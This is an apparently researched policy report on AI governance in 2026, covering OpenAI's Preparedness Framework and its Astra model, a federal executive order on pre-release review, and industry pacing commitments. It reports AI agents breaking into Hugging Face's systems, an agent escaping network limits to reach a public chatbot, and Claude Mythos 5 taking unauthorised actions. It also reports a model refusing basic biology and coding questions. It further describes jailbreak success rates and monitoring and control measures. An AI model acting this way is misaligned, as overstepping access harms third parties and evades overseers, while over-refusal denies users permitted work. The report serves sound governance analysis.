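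The clause still lets the least careful developer set a very low minimum. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI requires 90 of itself, a careful rival has 80 and a careless one has 20. If the careless company releases a Critical model, OpenAI can meet the third condition with any score above 20. Only the first condition could keep OpenAI's score much higher, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. The first condition is also easier to meet after the careless release, because a second dangerous model may add little to the risk from the first.

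A rival's release can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the "baseline risk" from models that other companies have deployed. This part of the framework does not separately require OpenAI to announce that a rival's model changed the decision, so OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor and treat that as part of its ordinary assessment.

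OpenAI didn't invoke the exception clause in its three posts about Astra between 7 August and 1 September. It claimed that its safeguards were good enough for a Critical model, so the Astra release tests only the main rule.

### What the rules required of Astra

The table compares the 2025 text with what OpenAI did at each step.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position | What the text required | What OpenAI did |
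|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It can't rule out Critical | Extra safeguards during development for a model forecast to reach Critical | Paused Astra work that didn't meet new security controls |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | A halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard; sufficient safeguards during development | Announced that the safeguards were sufficient |
| 3 September | Astra is ready for release | Sufficient safeguards, and a public account of the tests and safeguards | Began the release, limited advanced cybersecurity work to selected testers, and published its safety results |

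OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion the night before. It introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions on its own. Work that didn't yet meet the new security requirements had to stop, but other work could continue.

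Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. The framework does seem to have required the extra safeguards. It is less clear that it required OpenAI to stop all work on Astra, because the halt applies to Critical models and OpenAI had only failed to rule out that Astra was one. Anthropic's 2025 policy explicitly covered this kind of doubt, and Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a result. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent rule for the halt, so OpenAI's leaders could read it as applying only to models shown to be Critical.

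Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was Critical and, in the same post, that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for release. By then, no work was still halted. OpenAI had continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls and had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August.

OpenAI formally accepted its strictest duty when it could say that it had already satisfied that duty. This order of events has an innocent explanation: expert testing takes time, and waiting for a firm answer before adding safeguards would have been worse. But a company that decides whether a condition is met also controls when it makes that decision.

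OpenAI also hasn't clearly set out the promised Critical standard. *Path to Astra* sets out two requirements that could be read as that standard: OpenAI's safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using the model against well-defended systems, and must quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model itself. But it doesn't give the thresholds each safeguard had to reach, so outsiders can't use it to work out whether another model would pass. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework first, but didn't.

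OpenAI may well have complied with the substance of its rules. Outsiders can check that it restricted the release and reported its tests, but they have to take its word that the safeguards met a Critical standard.

### The evidence OpenAI published

The evidence that Astra was dangerous is fairly strong. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two unreported flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

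The evidence that the safeguards worked is harder to interpret. On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell by nearly four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten jailbreaks would have about a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to screen for abuse and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts. The published refusal rate therefore doesn't measure how often a determined attacker would defeat the whole system.

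OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems it had no permission to touch. It gave the models very hard or impossible tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, though zero attacks in 100 tests would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. OpenAI designed the tests after one of its own incidents, so Astra may have done better on this kind of misbehaviour than it would on a kind nobody had thought of.

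The most serious doubt came from OpenAI's own report on the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis for the Futurum Group, Patience (2026) pointed out that the report records a real decline in how easily people can monitor Astra's reasoning for signs of misalignment. OpenAI's second line of defence depends partly on that monitoring. So although Astra may behave better than earlier models, OpenAI may also be less able to notice when it misbehaves.

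eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version of the model refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. OpenAI initially allowed only a small group of testers to use the model for such tasks, and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

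These restrictions had a firmer basis in written rules than Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, because OpenAI's framework had a cybersecurity threshold and Anthropic's policy didn't. An OpenAI executive who wanted to release Astra without safeguards would have had to break the framework or argue that the risk was already low enough. But the framework didn't determine how strict the restrictions had to be. It lists limiting access to trusted users as one possible safeguard and leaves the choice to OpenAI.

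### Which pauses the rules required

OpenAI also slowed its training that summer. In July, during a cybersecurity test, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by stopping some research work that could run code or reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer.

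The framework didn't clearly require the two-week pause. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working, the framework commits it to check the evidence and review the safeguards, but not to stop training in the meantime. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", which also suggests that the pause was a judgement by leaders. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it wouldn't need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report.

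The hold on the largest run comes closer to following a rule. That run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI already suspected that Astra was Critical, so a cautious reading of the framework would have required stopping it. But OpenAI explained the hold as a way to gather more evidence that its models were aligned, and didn't mention the duty to halt.

OpenAI did use the pause to fix a gap in its practices. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. Any rule that applies stricter controls only to models already judged dangerous can fail this way. OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If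 staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. This is a fairly large commitment, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the work being monitored.

In September, OpenAI paused again after further incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. This time its written rules gave it a stronger reason to stop. Astra was now classified as Critical, which meant it needed sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release, and an agent getting around its network restrictions is evidence that the safeguards aren't sufficient. Yet OpenAI later described the pause as a choice. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most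 capable models despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

A pause that sets a developer back is better evidence of its intentions than a statement that it would wait if its rivals did. But OpenAI had other reasons to stop, since another break-in would have harmed its reputation and might have brought lawsuits or regulation. The pause shows that a leading developer will sometimes slow down alone after visible failures, but it is weaker evidence that one would do so for a danger that hasn't yet caused an incident.

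OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public on 28 September. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The Preparedness Framework also forbids the release of a High or Critical model without sufficient safeguards, so a written rule probably supported the decision. But the chief executive decides what counts as sufficient, and he could have accepted the remaining risk. On the public evidence, the rule gave OpenAI's leaders a good reason to hold the model back, but the decision depended on their judgement.

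OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, on 5 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 delayed a product by weeks if GPT-6.2 is a corrected version of that model. By the end of November, OpenAI was writing about the September training pause in the past tense and proposing that all developers be required to prove their safeguards before crossing an agreed level of capability.

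### Practices that the framework doesn't yet contain

OpenAI promised in August to revise the framework, most of which dated from 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It doesn't appear to have published a new version by the end of November. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, released on the day the GPT-6.1 news broke, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear companies prepare. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

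By 18 November, OpenAI was saying that a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release to customers. It also thought frontier training should happen without live internet access. These rules cover stages that the 2025 framework mostly left to discretion, and a ban on internet access is much easier to check than a duty to minimise risk "sufficiently".

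In its blog post, OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's conclusions, whereas the 2025 framework required the group to review every release the framework covered. The post may just be loosely worded, or the new reviews could sometimes bypass the group. Only a revised framework would settle the matter.

Until OpenAI adds the new practices to its published framework, its leaders can abandon them without amending it. They may also have a legal reason to leave some of them out, because California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In February, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking that law with an earlier model, but the company disputes the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

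## Government review before release under Executive Order 14409

OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision on a release to the company's chief executive. But in June 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Two weeks earlier, the government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone. Both interventions came within a month of an executive order that set up a review of new models and described it as voluntary.

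### What the order says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the review. They had to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, decides which models exceed the threshold after consulting other officials.

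The departments also had to design a framework under which a developer could do three things:

1. ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners.

The order adds that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

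The review is narrow. Its 30 days come before a developer gives the model to its partners, and the order gives the government no part in the later decision to release it to everyone. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the order couldn't lawfully have made the review compulsory, because it cites no statute that would support such a requirement. But the disclaimer limits only what that section authorises. Another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, which include the Commerce Department's power over exports.

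### Anthropic's 19 days offline

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, along with Claude Mythos 5, the more capable cybersecurity system on which it is built. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough to release such a model publicly. Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had since spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards.

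Three days after the launch, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Export controls can apply within the country because the law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as a "deemed export", according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that day.

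Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says that Amazon researchers had used the model to get information about carrying out a cyberattack, and that this led to the directive.

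Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it also said the government had presented its evidence only verbally. If so, outsiders had little evidence they could use to check whether the flaws were minor.

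The government began to relent on 26 June, when it let a small group use Mythos 5 again. DW describes the group as American cybersecurity firms, but *Fable's Return and Fallout* says it consisted of government organisations. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government. It had also added safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity requests and passed them to an older, weaker model. Some users then complained that Fable refused basic biology questions and ordinary coding tasks.

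According to the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and customers got Fable back on 1 July, after 19 days. Press accounts of the shutdown's length vary from two to three weeks.

### OpenAI's limited launch

On 26 June, with Fable still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The request to limit the release had come after the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology raised concerns. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) cites a report that Sam Altman told his staff the administration would approve customers case by case.

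The government issued no legal order this time. OpenAI's own framework didn't clearly require a limited launch, since the company had concluded that GPT-5.6 was below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists uncertainty about the model's abilities as one reason for the phased release. But Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had been planning an open launch and changed the plan at the government's request.

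That statement is unusually useful evidence because the chief executive said what OpenAI had planned, whereas outsiders usually can't tell what a developer would have done without a voluntary rule. He had a reason to blame the government for a delay that customers disliked, but OpenAI would have gained little by inventing a request from an administration whose goodwill it needed.

On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which followed that month. The order's text does not give the government the power to approve a broad launch. The 30-day period ends before a developer starts sharing a model with partners, which OpenAI was already doing.

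OpenAI may still have had a good commercial reason to agree. It waited 12 days for approval, while Anthropic's models were offline for 19. If a lost day costs the same in either case, waiting costs less on average than refusing when a refusal has more than a 63% chance of leading to a shutdown like Anthropic's. If a lost day after launch costs twice as much, because customers already rely on the model, the threshold falls to 32%. OpenAI also kept some customers during the preview, which reduced the cost of waiting, and on 26 June it couldn't know when Anthropic's shutdown would end.

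The left-leaning Center for American Progress concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the programme is "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank more sympathetic to the administration, had already made much the same argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the GPT-5.6 launch. The Center for American Progress goes too far when it calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order, because the order's disclaimer never covered the Commerce Department's separate powers. It does concede that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

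### Five questions for the framework

Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that governments can reasonably review powerful models before release. She is concerned about whether officials follow a procedure or do what they think best. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out which models the review covers, how long it can last, who gets early access, how to contest a decision and what the public will learn.

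A developer can't reliably predict whether the order will cover its model. The order names the relevant kind of capability and the official who decides, but the threshold isn't public. De Mooy would keep the NSA's tests secret but publish the categories of capability and the standard of evidence. Export rules have worked this way for decades, with public limits on encryption strength and computing hardware performance.

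A public threshold for the computing power used in training would be easier to apply. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. But a developer can stay just below the threshold, and further training that takes relatively little computing power can make a model much more capable. De Mooy would therefore use the threshold only to select models for closer examination.

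The order allows "up to 30 days" for review but doesn't say when the period starts, whether officials can extend it or what happens when it ends. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. Allowing release by default is reasonable for a model that stays on the developer's servers but more dangerous for one whose weights will be published.

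The record contains even less about how officials choose who gets early access. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations had it by early August, with no published criteria. Under the order, early access should promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Those aims might favour a hospital network over an advertising company, but they wouldn't settle a choice between two hospitals. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly give one political party a model before an election and refuse the other, though it offers no evidence that this has happened. An elected government has a better claim to choose the recipients than Anthropic had with Mythos Preview, but applicants who don't know the criteria can't show that officials misapplied them.

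The order gives developers no way to appeal a decision, and it states that it creates no legally enforceable rights against the government. That clause doesn't rule out a lawsuit over export controls, which rest on other law. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the Commerce Department for more than two weeks. De Mooy proposes giving developers a written explanation, a stated way to end a restriction and an appeal to a different authority. Anthropic has said it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

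Most public information about the two interventions comes from the companies, which had their own reasons for what they disclosed. According to De Mooy, soon after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models. She asks for disclosures that would be of little use to an attacker: yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, plus prompt notice of any restriction.

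### A finished framework that stayed secret

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. Two days later, an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House wouldn't say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

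National security explains part of this secrecy. The order classifies the benchmark, presumably because details of the tests could show attackers which methods the NSA takes seriously, or help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. The order also protects companies' confidential information. With GPT-5.6, the administration reportedly wanted American intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. These are good reasons for early access and secret tests, but they don't explain why the public can't see the time limits or the appeal process.

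The secrecy also favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported on 9 September that the big developers had read the framework, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right was asking for it to be published. The procedure already suits large companies better because it assumes that a developer gives a model to selected partners before releasing it widely. A small company that publishes its weights immediately may have no such stage, and it can't prepare for the framework without having read it.

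The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would affect safety as well as diplomacy, because American developers would lose one of their most capable outside testers, Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards.

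### Unequal treatment and official discretion

The government treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently. Anthropic received a compulsory order after its launch and lost all users of both models, while OpenAI received a request beforehand and kept its partners. One innocent explanation is that somebody had reported a specific jailbreak of Fable, which was already on sale, whereas GPT-5.6 wasn't yet public and OpenAI agreed to wait.

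But the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. In February, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to provide a model without restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws, it is hard to see why the June directive covered only Anthropic's models. Two cases are too few to tell whether officials were punishing a critic or responding to a real difference in risk. If the government had published its criteria and given written reasons, outsiders could at least have compared the two decisions.

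The government had enough leverage to delay a frontier release. Of the four powers, it could judge a model, change the conditions and impose a penalty, while the developer kept only a formal right not to take part. That is much more outside control than Anthropic's reviewers or OpenAI's board have exercised over a release. But a procedural rule should give a similar result whoever applies it, and these decisions depended heavily on the officials involved. Depending on how cautious they were, officials could have let GPT-5.6 launch in June or kept it in preview until August without breaking a published rule. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the review process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", in remarks that PYMNTS quotes from Politico.

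A clear public procedure could also ease the competitive pressure on developers. If they are in an assurance game, a review that visibly applied to all of them could give each one the confidence to wait. A secret framework provides much less assurance, because even a company that has read it can't check whether officials are holding its rivals to the same terms unless the government reveals which models it reviewed and for how long.

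## The offers to slow down together, July to December 2026

When a government review is secret, a developer has little assurance that its rivals are also waiting. In the second half of 2026, employees and executives at the leading companies tried to provide some of that assurance. They publicly called for slower progress, and Anthropic and OpenAI each postponed some work without waiting to see what its rivals would do.

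The companies had been further apart in June, when Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development and OpenAI said that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, describes Anthropic's June position as a pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. A single rival's refusal would release Anthropic from such a pledge.

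### A request from the companies' own staff

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The statement warns that companies may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that research.

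The signatories didn't promise to slow down, and they didn't yet ask anyone else to. An executive could sign the statement and release a model the next day without contradicting it. The signatories said they stopped short of this because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge, meaning that people know something and know that others know it too. He also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Common knowledge matters in an assurance game because even if A privately suspects that B would like to wait, A still has to worry that B doesn't trust A. A public list of names reduces that worry more than the same opinions expressed in private. But the signatories'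 comments were personal, and most signatories have no authority over a release.

### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic had already paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, who had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old jobs. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that OpenAI had also paused some training, but that neither company was stopping altogether. Each company was dealing with its own incidents, so these pauses are weak evidence of whether either would wait for the sake of an agreement.

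On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had been much faster since roughly the summer. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown that a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the whole internet. His plan had three steps:

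1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not its rivals followed, but the other two need somebody else's agreement. The first step was a sensible place to start, because Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that restraint often depends on how soon rivals can detect a breach.

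Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also supported Amodei's call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. The article doesn't place Meta on either side. A company gives up very little by expressing general support for a slowdown. OpenAI's reply was a better test of its intentions because it included a promise that outsiders could check.

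### What the evaluators can see

Both companies gave evaluators access before the end of November, but on quite different terms. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR researchers company computers, office space and access to internal tools, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

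| | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A narrower question agreed with each group |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share what they would tell a colleague working on alignment risk, with a few exceptions | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff who aren't on an approved list |
| Publishing | Anthropic can't veto a report but can remove material in narrow categories fixed beforehand | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Transluce can't publish results about models used only internally |

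Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two tiers of evaluator below METR, which is the only group in the top tier. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval before they publish.

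Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice. Six people who must read a frontier company's internal reports while designing their own tests will miss things. A bank examiner also works for an authority that can penalise the bank. METR can only look, ask questions and publish, and Anthropic decides what to do about the findings.

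OpenAI promised "employee-like access" in September, but the programme falls well short of that. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen access over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the company was retreating from Altman's pledge.

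The engagements are also short. Apollo has six people for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups and the questions they will study, including whether models could secretly work against their developers. His main complaint is that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first job Amodei had given embedded evaluators. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it works much like a contractor. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

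METR therefore works inside both companies but can't assure each equally about the other. It is well placed to notice if Anthropic abandons a safety commitment. At OpenAI, it has agreed to look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had deeper access for a separate investigation, published on 5 November. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's private data and interviewing its researchers. From this, it estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the speedup to Anthropic's own use of AI, though humans still directed the research.

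The fastest progress involved models the public couldn't use, so outsiders who looked only at released products would have had much less reason to think progress was speeding up. After reading the investigation, METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatically faster research (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Five days after publication, Anthropic told investors that it had met that threshold. It might have told them anyway, since it was already preparing its own analysis, but staying silent would have been harder after METR's report.

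Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed some of the findings that most influenced METR. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes, "We redacted a lot," and says that explaining exactly what drove the increase would help rivals go faster too. That danger is real, so a company can have good safety reasons for withholding the evidence that outsiders most need.

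### Six weeks, fourteen days and a hold on releases

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay setting out what Anthropic was doing on its own. The company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

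Anthropic is using the time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal software weaknesses. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei acknowledges they will recover some of the lost time.

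Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between an eighth and a quarter of the 6-to-12-month lead he thinks they have over Chinese models. Anthropic probably gave up more in an earlier delay. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead.

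Under the second measure, when Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Suppose the new model lets researchers work 25% faster. The work they do during the 14-day wait would have taken 11.2 days with the new model, so they lose 2.8 days. If the new model doubles their speed, they lose 7 days. The wait therefore delays research more when each new model speeds it up more, which is when Amodei most wants to slow the cycle down.

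Anthropic has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay. Claude Fable 5.2 went on general sale on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement, so the hold either began after that date or didn't cover that model. A hold on releases does little to slow AI research if the company's own staff can keep using the unreleased models.

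Unlike the June pledge, these measures don't depend on what rivals do, but outsiders can't easily check them. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research, though the same experiment can serve both. METR's researchers might be able to check which projects used a new model during the 14 days, but Tech Trenches found nothing in the essay that assigns anyone to do so.

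Anthropic had also disclosed the delay before 30 November. On 26 October it told prospective investors that it had put off pretraining a new model for "more than a month", and it listed this among the risks to its business. The claim is more credible because a false statement in a share prospectus can bring legal penalties.

The cost of the delay is less clear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the newly listed stock that day, and investors already knew about the delay. The rise is therefore weak evidence of whether investors thought six weeks mattered.

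### What Amodei wants Congress to require

Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough. He proposes a federal law with five elements, most of which are stricter versions of something Anthropic already does.

| Subject | Anthropic's own practice | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Regular reports, with a shorter analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | Also before each training run and before internal use |
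| Testing | Outside testers that Anthropic chooses | Mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license |
| Embedded evaluators | Six METR researchers | Required, with access like that of an employee |
| Using a new model to build the next | 14-day wait | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Dangerous capabilities | The company decides when its safeguards are good enough | Power to block training or deployment if safety hasn't kept up |

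The longer wait could change research considerably. METR's report covers three internal models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, roughly one or two months apart. At that rate, a 90-day wait would keep a new model out of capability research until after its successor had finished training, so companies would normally do that research with an older model. Humans would have more time to study each new model, though a company might respond by classifying more of its work as safety research.

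The proposal would also take away most of a developer's control over the rule that binds it. An outside body would judge the model and could block it, and the company couldn't amend the law when compliance became expensive. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from being sued for negligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points.

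Anthropic had been offering Congress a weaker proposal only six weeks earlier. Tech Trenches describes a leaked 37-page draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model. The department would have to show an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

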